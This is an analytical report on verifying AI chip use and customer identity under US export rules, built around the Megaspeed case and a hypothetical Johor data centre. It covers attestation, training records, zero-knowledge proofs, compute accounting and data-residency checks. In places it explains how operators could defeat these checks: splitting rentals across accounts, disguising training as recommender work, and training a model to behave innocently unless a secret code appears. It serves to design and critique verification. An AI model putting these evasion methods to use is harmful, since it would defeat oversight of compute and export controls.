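Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that prosecutors have tied to the Super Micro case, shows how long it can take to establish who controls a company and whom it supplies. The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for potential export violations. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials visited it and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement, issued on 16 November 2026, announced no charges against Megaspeed.

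Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), it learned of the American interest only at the June visit, so for about four months it did not know that the US was investigating the same company. The police wanted to know whether servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia had been sent on elsewhere. They could not rely on the companies' declarations and asked for records from the countries where the servers came from and ended up. The ministry complained that Super Micro gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to US authorities had produced little.

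The official findings are narrower than the allegations:

| Question | What officials found or did | What is still open or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the servers go? | Singapore traced exports to Malaysia | Whether someone then sent them elsewhere |
| Who ran Megaspeed? | Singapore identified Alice Huang as its former chief executive, chair and one of its key controllers | The role of six other people whom the police are investigating |
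| Did Alice Huang commit an offence over the declarations? | The police found insufficient evidence, but warned her for knowingly playing down her role in the company | The investigation of Megaspeed itself continues |
| Did chips go to Chinese customers? | BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion | US prosecutors allege it, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing |

The "significant risk" wording comes from BIS's decision on 23 November 2026 to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The listing bars Megaspeed from buying US-made chips without a licence (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026), and BIS would probably refuse one (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). But BIS referred to the risk of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, and the rule does not state that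 any diversion occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Megaspeed has said that it complies with US and local law (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026).

News organisations have also reported that officials suspected Alice Huang of spying for China. Reuters could not verify those reports and Beijing rejects them, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. Even if she were spying, that would not show who used Megaspeed's chips.

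The listing also shows why customer checks are difficult. Four of the seven companies, MSFusion, Speedmatrix, Apex Enterprise Solutions and Swiftdata, don't have "Megaspeed" in their names, so before the listing a simple name search would have missed them. The Singaporean and Thai Megaspeed companies share an alias, 7Road International. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Thai company's registered address was a two-desk office in a Bangkok co-working space, with little sign of activity when a reporter visited. A supplier that asked Megaspeed who controlled it would have relied on the company's own account, as the police did when Alice Huang played down her role.

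With location checks and a chip registry, the Singapore police might have answered their question about the servers much sooner, but these tools would not have identified the customers using any chips that stayed in South-East Asia. Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. If those sites were linked, serving covered customers with about 1 percent of that computing power would now exceed the threshold.

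Customer checks can still be useful even though the investigations are moving slowly, because refusing to do business with a company requires much less evidence than bringing criminal charges. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS listed the company. A data centre can likewise turn away a customer that won't explain its ownership, without proving any wrongdoing.

### Privacy and trade secrets

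If BIS received every log entry from Johor, it could learn which companies were training models, how large the training runs were and when they began. This information would be valuable to competitors if it leaked. Logs that name individual employees also contain personal data, and a Malaysian hospital or ministry might object to a foreign government knowing when its staff used the machines. Some honest customers would probably move to data centres that collect less information about them, perhaps ones that use Chinese chips.

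If the operator kept everything secret, BIS would have only the operator's word. As a reasonable compromise, the operator could keep the detailed log, send BIS a daily hash and totals for large customers, and open particular entries to an independent auditor when there is cause for suspicion. Most customers rent far fewer than 758 chips, so BIS might not need reports on them. But any reporting limit gives customers a reason to split their rentals across accounts. If operators reported only customers with 100 chips or more, a covered company could exceed the federal threshold by using eight accounts of 95 to 99 chips each.

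### Proving only the parent's country

Section 744.24 depends mainly on where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, so in principle a customer could prove those facts and keep the rest private. For the parent's country, it could work like this:

1. An issuer whom BIS trusts examines the forecasting company's ownership. It lists the company's name, its shareholders, the country of its ultimate parent (say, Japan) and an expiry date.
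2. The issuer adds a different long random number to each item and hashes the result. It signs the list of hashes together with the company's public key.
3. The company gives the operator the signed list, but reveals only the country, the expiry date and the random numbers that go with them.
4. The operator hashes those two items, finds the results in the list and checks the issuer's signature.
5. The operator sends a new random number, and the company signs it to show that it holds the secret key.

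The operator learns that the parent is in Japan and when the credential expires, but not who the shareholders are. Without the added random numbers, the operator could hash the names of likely shareholders until one matched.

The list of hashes is the same every time, so two operators who compared their lists could tell that they had the same customer. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can avoid this privacy problem. The company could prove that it has a valid credential and that its parent is outside the listed countries, without naming the parent's country or showing the hashes.

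More privacy can make it harder to add up a customer's chips, however. Suppose covered customers could also use such credentials, so that operators could serve them up to the threshold. If the credentials were completely unlinkable, the Chinese company with 300 chips through each of three resellers would look like three unrelated customers. The issuer could instead put a secret group number into the credential of every company with the same parent, and the credential could then produce a code:

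code = hash(group number, year)

All the companies in a group would produce the same code that year, so the operator could add up the three lots of 300 without learning the group's name. This works only if the issuer knows that the companies belong to the same group and the resellers pass on their clients' real credentials.

Someone therefore has to investigate the company and vouch for the answer. A company register can certify what a company filed, but may not have checked it. A bank has probably checked its account holders to prevent money laundering, though it may have had no reason to find out where their ultimate parent company is run from. An accredited auditor could read contracts and shareholder agreements, but might be lenient with a client that pays its fees. A government agency has stronger powers, yet Singapore's police still needed records from abroad to investigate Megaspeed.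 BIS would have to decide which issuers to accept, and stop accepting those that made careless mistakes or lost control of their signing keys.

It would also have to decide how far an operator could rely on the credential as due diligence. An operator that sees only "parent: Japan" can't tell that the company has two desks and no revenue. The credential can also go out of date. If the issuer signed a 90-day credential on 1 March and a Chinese group bought the company on 15 March, the credential would be wrong for its remaining 76 days unless somebody told the issuer to revoke it.

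## Can anyone prove what the chips are used for?

Since November 2026, whether the operator of the Johor data centre needs a licence to serve a customer can depend on what the customer does with the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempts from its remote-access rule "commercial recommender systems", which online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show people. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. For other work, the exporter or the data centre's owner or operator must obtain a licence to supply a covered customer with more than 12 million TPP. BIS considers applications case by case.

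Suppose a Shenzhen company with a shopping app rents 800 of the 1,000 H100s to recommend products. It is above the threshold, but the exemption applies. In June it moves the same 800 chips to training a large language model, and the exemption no longer covers the work. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as reaching a change from a permitted use to a restricted one after the original export, so someone would need a licence from that point. The chips, the building, the customer and its owners are all the same as before. (The exemption does not remove the separate requirement for a licence to send the chips to Malaysia.)

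The rule covers running models as well as training them. BIS wants to keep covered companies from running advanced models that could support military or intelligence work, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage, so a trained chatbot that is answering questions is not exempt. The operator has to show that the chips are running a recommender, and ruling out training would not be enough.

How much the operator has to prove may depend on which chips BIS counts towards the threshold. If chips doing exempt work do not count, the Shenzhen company could rent the whole site and use up to 94 of the 125 servers for any purpose. The operator would then need to prove only that the other 31 servers never did anything but recommend products. If exempt chips do count, any work on the site other than recommending products could be a violation.

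The obvious check is to compare the customer's declared use with its line of business. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low, though it requires no access to the data centre. It is particularly weak at distinguishing recommendation systems from language models, because large internet companies often work on both. ByteDance, for instance, runs the video app Douyin, which depends on recommendations, and also develops the Doubao language models.

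Recommenders and language models can also be similar programs, so neither a model's size nor the general form of its calculations shows which it is. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), by Zhai, Liao and colleagues at Meta, describes a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters that predicts a user's next action from the sequence of past ones, much as a language model predicts the next word.

### Running an approved program

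The first kind of technical evidence is an attestation that the machine has loaded a particular program. The GPU's own report covers only firmware and settings, so the processor would have to supply this evidence, with the GPU reports bound to it. For the shopping company it could work like this:

1. An auditor reads the recommender's source code, builds the program from it and records the hash.
2. The operator loads the program into protected virtual machines, and each processor signs a report containing the hash and the auditor's nonce.
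3. The auditor compares the hash with the approved one.
4. While it runs, the program counts its own work and signs the totals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists workload size and operating hours among the properties that such reports could cover.

If the processor's key is safe, a matching hash is good evidence that the approved program started on that machine. The customer has to show the auditor its code but not its data. Confidential computing slows the work slightly, and the audit takes the auditor's time. Comparing hashes almost never produces an error, but the check can fail if someone copies the key or the auditor makes a mistake.

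A bigger weakness is that the approved program may be able to do almost anything. Most AI software is general-purpose and loads a model from a file. If the auditor approves such a program, its hash will be the same whether the file contains a recommender or a language model. The approved program therefore has to be narrow. For example, it could accept and return only product numbers.

The customer can evade even that. A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of numbered word fragments. If the customer relabelled 100,000 fragments as products, a program that predicts the next purchase could predict the next fragment instead, and somebody outside the data centre could turn the "products" back into text.

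The auditor could test the model itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that trusted execution environments could let one party evaluate another's model using only code that both have approved, without either side seeing the other's secrets. Comparing hashes of the code and weights would show whether the tested model was the one in daily use. If the auditor knew the relabelling, it could ask the "recommender" to finish a sentence or fix a piece of software. Otherwise, it could look for statistical patterns typical of text but unusual in shopping data.

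Companies often retrain recommenders on recent clicks, so someone would have to repeat the test for each new set of weights. A customer could also train its model to behave like a recommender unless the input contained a secret code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that the science of evaluating models is at an early stage.

### Training records that a checker partly repeats

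Attestation identifies the program at the start of a job. A training record is meant to explain the result. Yonadav Shavit set out the idea in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which asked how governments could verify limits on large training runs. In outline:

1. Firmware on each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, in the form of a hash that an inspector can collect later.
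2. The trainer keeps a transcript of the run, with the data, the settings, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights.
3. The inspector picks some chips at random, collects their hashes and asks the trainer for the transcript that explains each one.
4. A checker loads one checkpoint from the transcript, repeats the next stretch of training and sees whether it arrives at the following checkpoint.

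The checker can repeat a random sample of the run instead of all of it. Suppose the transcript has 1,000 segments and the trainer has falsified 20 of them. If the checker repeats 50 segments chosen at random, it has about a 64 percent chance of picking at least one false segment, while doing 5 percent of the original computation. For a 95 percent chance, it would have to repeat about 140. A trainer who falsified only one segment would usually go undetected, but could not hide much work in it.

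Two runs of the same computation may not match exactly, even if nobody cheats, because computers round numbers and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds billions of numbers, and the order can vary with the model of chip and the way the software divides the work.

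If the checker accepts results that are only close to its own, a dishonest trainer can exploit the tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, avoided this by calculating with extra precision and recording how the trainer rounded borderline values. They reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia GPU. The larger of their two models had 117 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have.

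A trainer might also lie about the data. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud found that a model predicts its most recent training data unusually well for a short time. A checker can therefore test a checkpoint on the examples it was supposedly just trained on. If it predicts them no better than examples that come later in the transcript, the trainer probably did not use the claimed examples. The trainer must also commit in advance to the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data, so that it cannot pick convenient ones later. In their experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those then known from earlier research on proofs of training. However, a state or a large company would have much more reason than academics did to look for new attacks.

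*TOPLOC* (2025), by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, describes a lighter check for finished models. As the model generates text, the operator stores a compact fingerprint of its internal values, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (word fragments). A checker with the same model can process the finished text faster than the operator generated it and compare the fingerprints. In tests with changed models, changed prompts and reduced numerical precision, the method had no false alarms and no misses. The tests did not cover whether the operator had also generated other text without storing a fingerprint.

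All these methods require the checker, or a machine acting on its behalf, to see the data and weights. The Shenzhen company would be unlikely to send its customers' purchase histories to BIS, and BIS would not trust a machine that the company had set up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes repeating the work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak secrets, and calls this "a tall order". The H100s in Johor also lack the firmware to take Shavit's snapshots. On later hardware, a FlexHEG guarantee processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work.

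### Proofs that reveal only the answer

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a trusted data centre, because the checker could confirm that a calculation was correct without seeing the weights or the data. This is possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it.

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a large AI model, is a good example. Suppose an operator claims that multiplying matrix *A* by matrix *B* gives *C*. The checker picks a random list of numbers *r* and tests whether

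*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

If *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the correct *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With *r* = (1, 2), both sides come to (63, 143). If the operator had changed the 50 to 51, the right-hand side would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes a trillion multiplications by the ordinary method, while this check takes 300 million. A wrong answer can occasionally pass, but the checker can make this arbitrarily unlikely by choosing the entries of *r* from a larger range of numbers.

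This simple test would reveal the matrices. Zero-knowledge systems apply related tests to numbers that the operator has committed to but not disclosed. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, then runs the model, expresses every step as equations, and produces a short proof that the committed weights satisfy them. The checker verifies the proof without repeating the run. If the cryptography is sound, a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

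Making the proof is the slow part. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. If the input had 2,048 tokens, the run itself would take about 5 × 10¹³ operations, which an H100 working at full speed could do in a twentieth of a second. Making the proof would then have taken thousands of times longer than the run.

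Training is harder to prove because each step depends on the one before. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports that generating a proof took about 15 minutes per training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters, processing 16 images at a time. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Checking a proof took only 130 milliseconds. An auditor could ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen calculations, but at that speed the Johor operator could not prove a full month's work.

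A faster proof would still show only that committed weights turned one hidden input into one output, not what the work was for. Proving that the model was a recommender would also require a mathematical definition of "recommender".

### Power, traffic and capacity

Outside signals such as power use can be measured without access to the customer's program. When many chips train one model together, they tend to calculate and then exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. When chips serve users, their workload varies with the time of day, with more requests in the evening than at four in the morning. A classifier, a program that has learned such patterns from jobs of known type, could use power readings to sort the Johor jobs into training and serving users.

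*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that telling AI training apart from serving customers is likely to be difficult against a determined opponent, although temporary access to the code would help by supplying correctly labelled examples. Good results on ordinary jobs are weak evidence that detection would work against such an opponent, because ordinary users do not disguise their work. A trainer could run useless calculations during pauses in activity, or slow the training down at night to imitate the drop in customer demand. This would use up some computing power, but perhaps not enough to deter the trainer.

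Companies keep retraining their recommender systems, so an honest shopping company would also produce the power pattern of a training job. Correctly detecting that training would not show that the company had done anything wrong.

Network traffic is harder to disguise if the operator physically limits it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this method as especially promising. In its example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else, which can carry generated text but not training updates. The method requires physical access and monitoring, but not access to code. Johor's 125 servers would make seven such groups, with 13 servers left over.

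Each group of 128 chips could still train a model by itself. At 40 percent of the H100's full speed with 16-bit numbers, it would do 1.3 × 10²³ operations in 30 days. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data, so this would be enough to train a model with 11 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. The limit prevents very large training runs but not smaller ones, and it might hinder a legitimate recommender system that needed more than 128 chips.

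The least technical signal is how much computing power a cloud provider has made available to each customer, which an auditor examines in a compute provisioning audit. Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive. An audit can reveal, for example, that a shopping app with 50,000 users has rented 800 H100s, which would be hard to explain, though the same number might be reasonable for an app with 300 million users.

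| Evidence | What it can show | Main cost | What the checker sees | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested program | An approved program started on this machine | 1.0–7.5% of speed in Nvidia's tests, and code review | The code | Practically none in comparing hashes, but the program may be too general |
| Training record | A declared run produced these weights | Repeating perhaps 5–14% of the run | Data and weights, unless all sides trust a shared machine | Caught all previously known attacks in the 2023 experiments |
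| Zero-knowledge proof | A calculation was correct | Thousands of times the original work in the 2024 example | The statement and the proof | Negligible if the cryptography is sound |
| Power or traffic pattern | What the work resembles | Sensors or network limits | Timing and volume | Depend on how hard the operator tries to disguise the work |
| Provisioning audit | How much capacity a customer received | An auditor's time and access | Customer records | A judgement of "medium", not a measured rate |

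### The hours that nobody can explain

The first three methods in the table can show that a declared job ran, but they cannot rule out undeclared jobs. The operator could provide valid evidence of running a recommender system on Monday, then train a language model on Tuesday without declaring it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests compute accounting as a remedy. The data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, checkers verify the entries, and the operator argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. In its simplest form,

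unexplained hours = total hours − verified work − verified idle time

In a 30-day month, the 1,000 Johor chips have 720,000 chip-hours. Suppose the operator can prove that 540,000 went to the recommender and that chips were idle or under repair for another 36,000. That leaves 144,000 chip-hours, or 20 percent, unaccounted for.

Whether this could hide a violation of the remote-access rule depends on how the hours were arranged, because the threshold concerns the power available at once:

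| How 144,000 chip-hours could be used | Combined TPP | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 chips for the whole month | 3.2 million | No |
| 400 chips for 15 days | 6.3 million | No |
| 760 chips for just under 8 days | 12.0 million | Yes, narrowly |
| 1,000 chips for 6 days | 15.8 million | Yes |

These cases look the same in a monthly total, so the register has to record which chips had unexplained use and when. A monthly average of 80 percent of use explained would be a poor standard for passing an audit.

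The Johor operator could also have done a lot of computing in the missing hours. At 40 percent of full speed, 144,000 chip-hours amount to about 2 × 10²³ operations, more than enough to train a model with 13 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. Over a year, the unexplained fifth would grow to 1.75 million chip-hours, enough to hide more than 60 percent of the official training run for DeepSeek-V3. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2.79 million hours for that run on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

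Improving a finished model takes far fewer chip-hours than training a new one. DeepSeek counted only 5,000 for the last stage of training V3, which taught it to follow instructions and answer well. One month's unexplained hours would cover that stage 28 times. An accounting system accurate enough to rule out training a large model from scratch could easily miss somebody adapting an existing one for military use. Better algorithms also let trainers do more with the same hours, so a margin that is safe this year may be too large in two years.

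Some of the 144,000 hours may have innocent explanations, such as crashed jobs, tests of new software or lost logs. A register with no gaps could also be false. If the operator logs an eight-hour recommender job as ten hours on every chip, the register will appear to account for all the time, but a fifth of it will be free for other work. A checker who repeats a sample of the jobs should therefore compare the running times as well as the results.

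Shavit's snapshots help reveal undeclared jobs because the chip records whatever is in its memory. Suppose each Johor chip took one snapshot a day at a time the operator could not predict, and a hidden job was using 20 percent of the chip-hours. An inspector who collected 15 random snapshots would have about a 96 percent chance of catching the hidden job at least once. The operator would then have to explain weights that matched no transcript. This works only if the operator cannot tamper with the firmware or clear the memory just before a snapshot.

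The accounting also has to include every site. A customer might use a small share of the hours at many data centres and combine the results over the internet. If 50 sites the size of Johor each had 2 percent of their hours unexplained, no single site would look alarming, but the unexplained hours would total 720,000 chip-hours a month, equal to Johor's entire capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that progress in such distributed training may require monitoring even relatively small data centres.

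### Models that learn from their own output

Many proposed agreements would limit training but allow inference, which means running a finished model. The two used to be fairly easy to tell apart in principle. Training changed the weights using a large amount of existing text, while inference used fixed weights to answer users.

Developers now often train models on text that the models generated themselves. A model might write 16 solutions to a mathematics problem, a program marks them, and the developer trains the model on the best one. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter and token, compared with six for training. If all the solutions are the same length, then for each parameter and each token of that length,

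generating = 16 × 2 = 32

training = 1 × 6 = 6

About 84 percent of the operations in this training method are inference. The chips would do the same calculations for a customer who wants 16 solutions. To tell whether the chips were being used for training, an observer who saw the model write all 16 would need to know what happened to them afterwards.

Generating the training data and training on it can also happen in different countries. Suppose the unexplained Johor chips each generated 1,000 tokens a second. In 144,000 chip-hours they would produce about 500 billion tokens, or roughly 2 terabytes of text, which fits on a portable drive. Even under a strict bandwidth limit, an engineer could carry the drive to Shenzhen and use the text to train a model on Chinese chips. No weights would change in Johor, so neither a transcript nor a power meter would reveal a training run there.

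BIS's rule partly avoids this problem because it covers running advanced models as well as training them. Someone checking a limit on training alone would have to track the generated text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concentrates on the first and largest stage of training, and acknowledges that agreements may eventually have to cover inference and the later stages of training.

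Thresholds based on training compute would not catch the Johor cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Running at 40 percent of full speed, all 1,000 Johor chips together would need about eight years to perform that many operations.

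### What the staff know

People who work with the model usually know what it is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that whistleblower programmes and interviews should be effective for a wide range of claims and have strong precedent. An engineer who maintains the Shenzhen company's software could tell a shopping recommender from a language model without a power trace, and might know about a job the operator had left out of the register.

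BIS would have to reach that engineer, who may live in China and risk prison by talking. The staff in Johor are easier to interview, but they may know only that a customer has reserved 800 chips and complains when one fails. Their evidence would be most useful for deciding where to look. If a technician reported that the "recommender" had stopped for six days in June while every server ran at full power, an auditor could ask for the register, electricity readings and model checkpoints from those days.

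## Can attestation prove that data stay in a country?

An export licence restricts the Johor chips, but other rules may apply to the data on them. Suppose a Malaysian hospital group rents 80 of the 1,000 H100s to analyse patients' scans, and its contract with the health ministry requires the scans to stay in Malaysia. Proving that the scans have stayed there is harder than proving where a chip is, because a chip can be in only one place, but anyone who can read a scan can copy it without changing the original.

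### Residency, sovereignty and transfer

Data residency concerns where an organisation stores or processes data. Section 77 of Australia's My Health Records Act 2012 is a strict example. The organisations that run the national health-record system must not "hold the records, or take the records, outside Australia". They also must not "process or handle the information relating to the records outside Australia", or let anyone else do so. (The Act exempts records that identify nobody.) Keeping the records on a server in Sydney is therefore not enough, because a contractor who opened one in Manila would probably be handling it outside Australia.

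Data sovereignty concerns whose law applies to the data. Ubuntu's *Sovereign clouds* warns that many people confuse it with residency, but a state can have either without the other. In a data embassy, a state keeps data abroad under its own law, with the host country's agreement. Monaco followed Estonia in setting one up in Luxembourg in 2021, according to Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*. The Abu Dhabi company G42 announced a commercial version in January 2026, which it says lets governments keep full legal authority over their data wherever the hardware is (MEA Tech Watch, *G42 Introduces Digital Embassies and Greenshield to Make AI Sovereignty Portable*, 2026). Foreign law can also reach data stored at home. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even if they are stored in another country.

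Transfer rules concern giving data to somebody abroad. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets personal data leave the EU, but under Article 44 a transfer "shall take place only if" the parties meet the conditions in Chapter V. For instance, the European Commission may have found the other country's protection adequate, or the parties may have signed standard contractual clauses.

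The GDPR does not define "transfer". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, set out three criteria in *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). The sender must be subject to the GDPR for the processing in question, it must send the data or make them available to a separate organisation, and that organisation must be outside the EU. Showing the data on a screen abroad is enough. The EDPB's examples include these:

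| Situation | Where the stored data are | Transfer under Chapter V? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee of a Polish company reads its database on a business trip outside the EU | In the EU | No, because the employee is part of the company |
| A support company outside the EU views its EU customers' data | In the EU | Yes |
| An EU provider with a foreign parent keeps a Danish customer's data in the EU, and nobody abroad has access | In the EU | No, unless the provider gives data to a foreign authority |
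| An Irish company sends staff records to its parent's database outside the EU | Outside the EU | Yes |

In the first three cases the server stays in the EU, so a location check would give the same result each time, although the legal answers differ. The answer also depends on which law applies, since the Polish employee's login is not a transfer under the GDPR, but a similar login to Australian health records could break section 77.

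### A location tag in the server's hardware

Cloud software often moves customers' work from one server to another automatically, sometimes across a border. Bartock, Scarfone and Feldman (2016) explained in a bulletin for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) why this matters: some countries' laws may require data on cloud servers to remain within national borders. NIST had published a first draft of a hardware-based remedy, *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud*, in December 2012. In the final version, Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2015) described a prototype on three Dell servers. It used a trusted platform module, a small security chip that stores keys and measurements, and it worked like this:

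1. When staff set up a server, they write a location tag into the module's permanent memory.
2. Each time the server starts, it adds the tag to one of the module's registers, as it does with the measurements of its software.
3. The module signs the registers together with a verifier's nonce.
4. The verifier compares the tag with the value on file from when staff set up the server. Management software can then refuse to move a customer's work to a server with the wrong tag or altered software.

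Bartock and colleagues suggest repeating the check frequently, for example every five minutes.

The signature makes the tag hard to change unnoticed. If an intruder changed the country, the new value would not match the one on file. But the fourth step compares the tag only with an earlier copy of itself. If staff wrote "Malaysia" into a server in Johor and someone then moved it to Singapore, the server would still sign the same tag correctly and keep passing the check. It would also pass if staff had written the wrong country in the first place.

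Bartock and colleagues write that the hardware root of trust is "seeded by the organization", so the evidence about location starts with what the staff entered. The method is still useful to an honest provider with sites in both countries. The provider's main risk is that software will send the hospital's scans to the wrong site, which correct tags can prevent.

A newer proposal, *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), uses live location readings instead of a fixed tag. The server would collect its position from a satellite receiver or a mobile network. The security module would then sign a hash of the position, the verifier's nonce, the time and a measurement of the software that collected the reading. This stops an operator from combining one server's location with another server's software report. The proposal is an individual draft,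 not an adopted internet standard.

The module will sign a position even if it is faked, so Krishnan and colleagues suggest grading the evidence. A single unauthenticated satellite fix gets the lowest grade. The highest grade requires authenticated satellite signals, a matching position from the mobile network, and checks for suspicious jumps in position. Using both sources makes a position harder to fake because an attacker would have to fake both at once.

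Even then, the mobile operator signs only the coordinates and their accuracy, not the nonce or the server's key. The signature alone does not show when the operator located the modem or which server the modem was attached to, so the verifier has to rely on the server's software to combine the readings faithfully.

Coordinates also have to be matched to a legal territory. Krishnan and colleagues leave open who would maintain the map of those territories, and under what authority. The border between Johor and Singapore is well defined, but a data embassy physically in Luxembourg could be subject to Estonian law.

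Delay measurements could also provide evidence of location, and Semiconductor Engineering reports that companies already use them for data sovereignty. A landmark in Singapore can help BIS rule out Shenzhen, but the hospital has to rule out Singapore itself. Suppose the data centre is 20 km from the border and the hospital puts a landmark in the building next door. To rule out Singapore, the reply would have to arrive within 0.2 milliseconds if signals travel at their speed in fibre, or within 0.13 milliseconds if they travel at the speed of light. A server on an ordinary internet connection would probably reply too slowly, so the hospital would need special equipment or an inspector.

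### Releasing the key only to an approved machine

Attestation can do more for data than report on the machine that holds them, because the data can be unreadable until the machine passes. Ubuntu describes this as releasing secrets on the basis of the machine's verified state. The technique is called attested key release. For the hospital it could work as follows:

1. The hospital encrypts the scans on its own premises. It keeps the decryption key in a key service, a separate computer that it controls.
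2. It sends the encrypted scans to Johor. The operator can store them but not read them.
3. A server in Johor loads the analysis program into a protected virtual machine. The program creates a new pair of keys and keeps the secret one inside the protected memory.
4. The key service sends a nonce. The processor signs a report containing a measurement of the program and a hash of the nonce, the new public key and the GPU's report.
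5. The key service checks the signatures and certificates. It then applies the hospital's policy, for instance that the program must be on an approved list and that there must be recent evidence that the server is in Malaysia.
6. If every check passes, the key service encrypts the scans' key with the program's public key and sends it to Johor. Only the program can unlock it.
7. The program decrypts the scans in protected memory, analyses them and encrypts the results for the hospital.

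Without the new public key in the fourth step, the operator could forward a genuine report from an approved machine, send its own public key to the key service, and receive the key to the scans.

The software check and the location check protect against different failures. If the operator fakes the software check, the key service could release the key to a program that copies the scans. If the operator fakes only the location check, the key goes to the approved program running in the wrong country. The scans may then stay confidential even though the hospital has broken its residency rule. A genuine attestation report can therefore be good evidence that the data are secret but weak evidence that they are in Malaysia.

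Withholding the decryption key until a server passes the required checks has a practical advantage over location checks on smuggled chips. A smuggled chip in Shenzhen can keep working without ever replying to a landmark server, but a server can't process encrypted scans without the key. The operator therefore has to pass the checks before it can do the work and get paid.

Moving the server later usually triggers a new check. The key is in the server's working memory, which loses its contents soon after the server loses power. If staff unplugged the server and drove it to Singapore, the program would have to ask for the key again. But a running virtual machine could move to another server over the network with the key still in its memory. The hospital should approve only configurations that forbid such moves or require the new server to pass the same checks first.

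The key service cannot take back a key it has released, but it could require the program to attest again every hour and erase the key if attestation fails. This protects the hospital only if the approved program erases the key. The hospital also needs a plan for a broken network link, since a strict one-hour limit could stop the analysis of urgent scans.

The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the trusted platform module, claims in *Enhancing Data Security and Residency through Trusted Confidential Computing* that a combination of protected execution, security modules and key management "can ensure compliance with data residency requirements". The combination can make compliance much easier to enforce, but it can ensure compliance only if the location evidence is true and the rule applies only to the machines that receive the key.

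### What companies offer

Most data-residency products start with a region setting. Cloudflare, an American company that runs a worldwide network for websites and applications, has three separate products for this. Regional Services limits where the company decrypts and handles web traffic, Geo Key Manager limits where it keeps customers' private keys, and Customer Metadata Boundary covers logs and other data about the traffic. Cloudflare lists which regions each product supports. Customers need all three types of control because a provider can process a message in Germany and log it in the United States.

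A region setting is an instruction to the provider. The provider may follow it, and may owe compensation if it does not, but the setting gives the customer no independent evidence of where the computers are.

The AI company Cohere offers customers a "vault", dedicated infrastructure for running its models. Cohere says attestation gives customers cryptographic proof of the environment that handles their data, but for data residency it points them to the choice of region. Attestation supports only the claim about the environment, so customers rely on Cohere and its suppliers for the location.

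Lucid Computing, a start-up, promises on its website that users can see "where their data lives", though it labels the product "Private Alpha". *Confidential Computing & TEEs*, a page in its documentation, states that "Hardware proves execution location". But a table on the same page lists what the hardware attests: the model, the programs that monitor it, the software environment and the configuration. The table does not list location, and Intel's and AMD's attestation reports do not contain it either.

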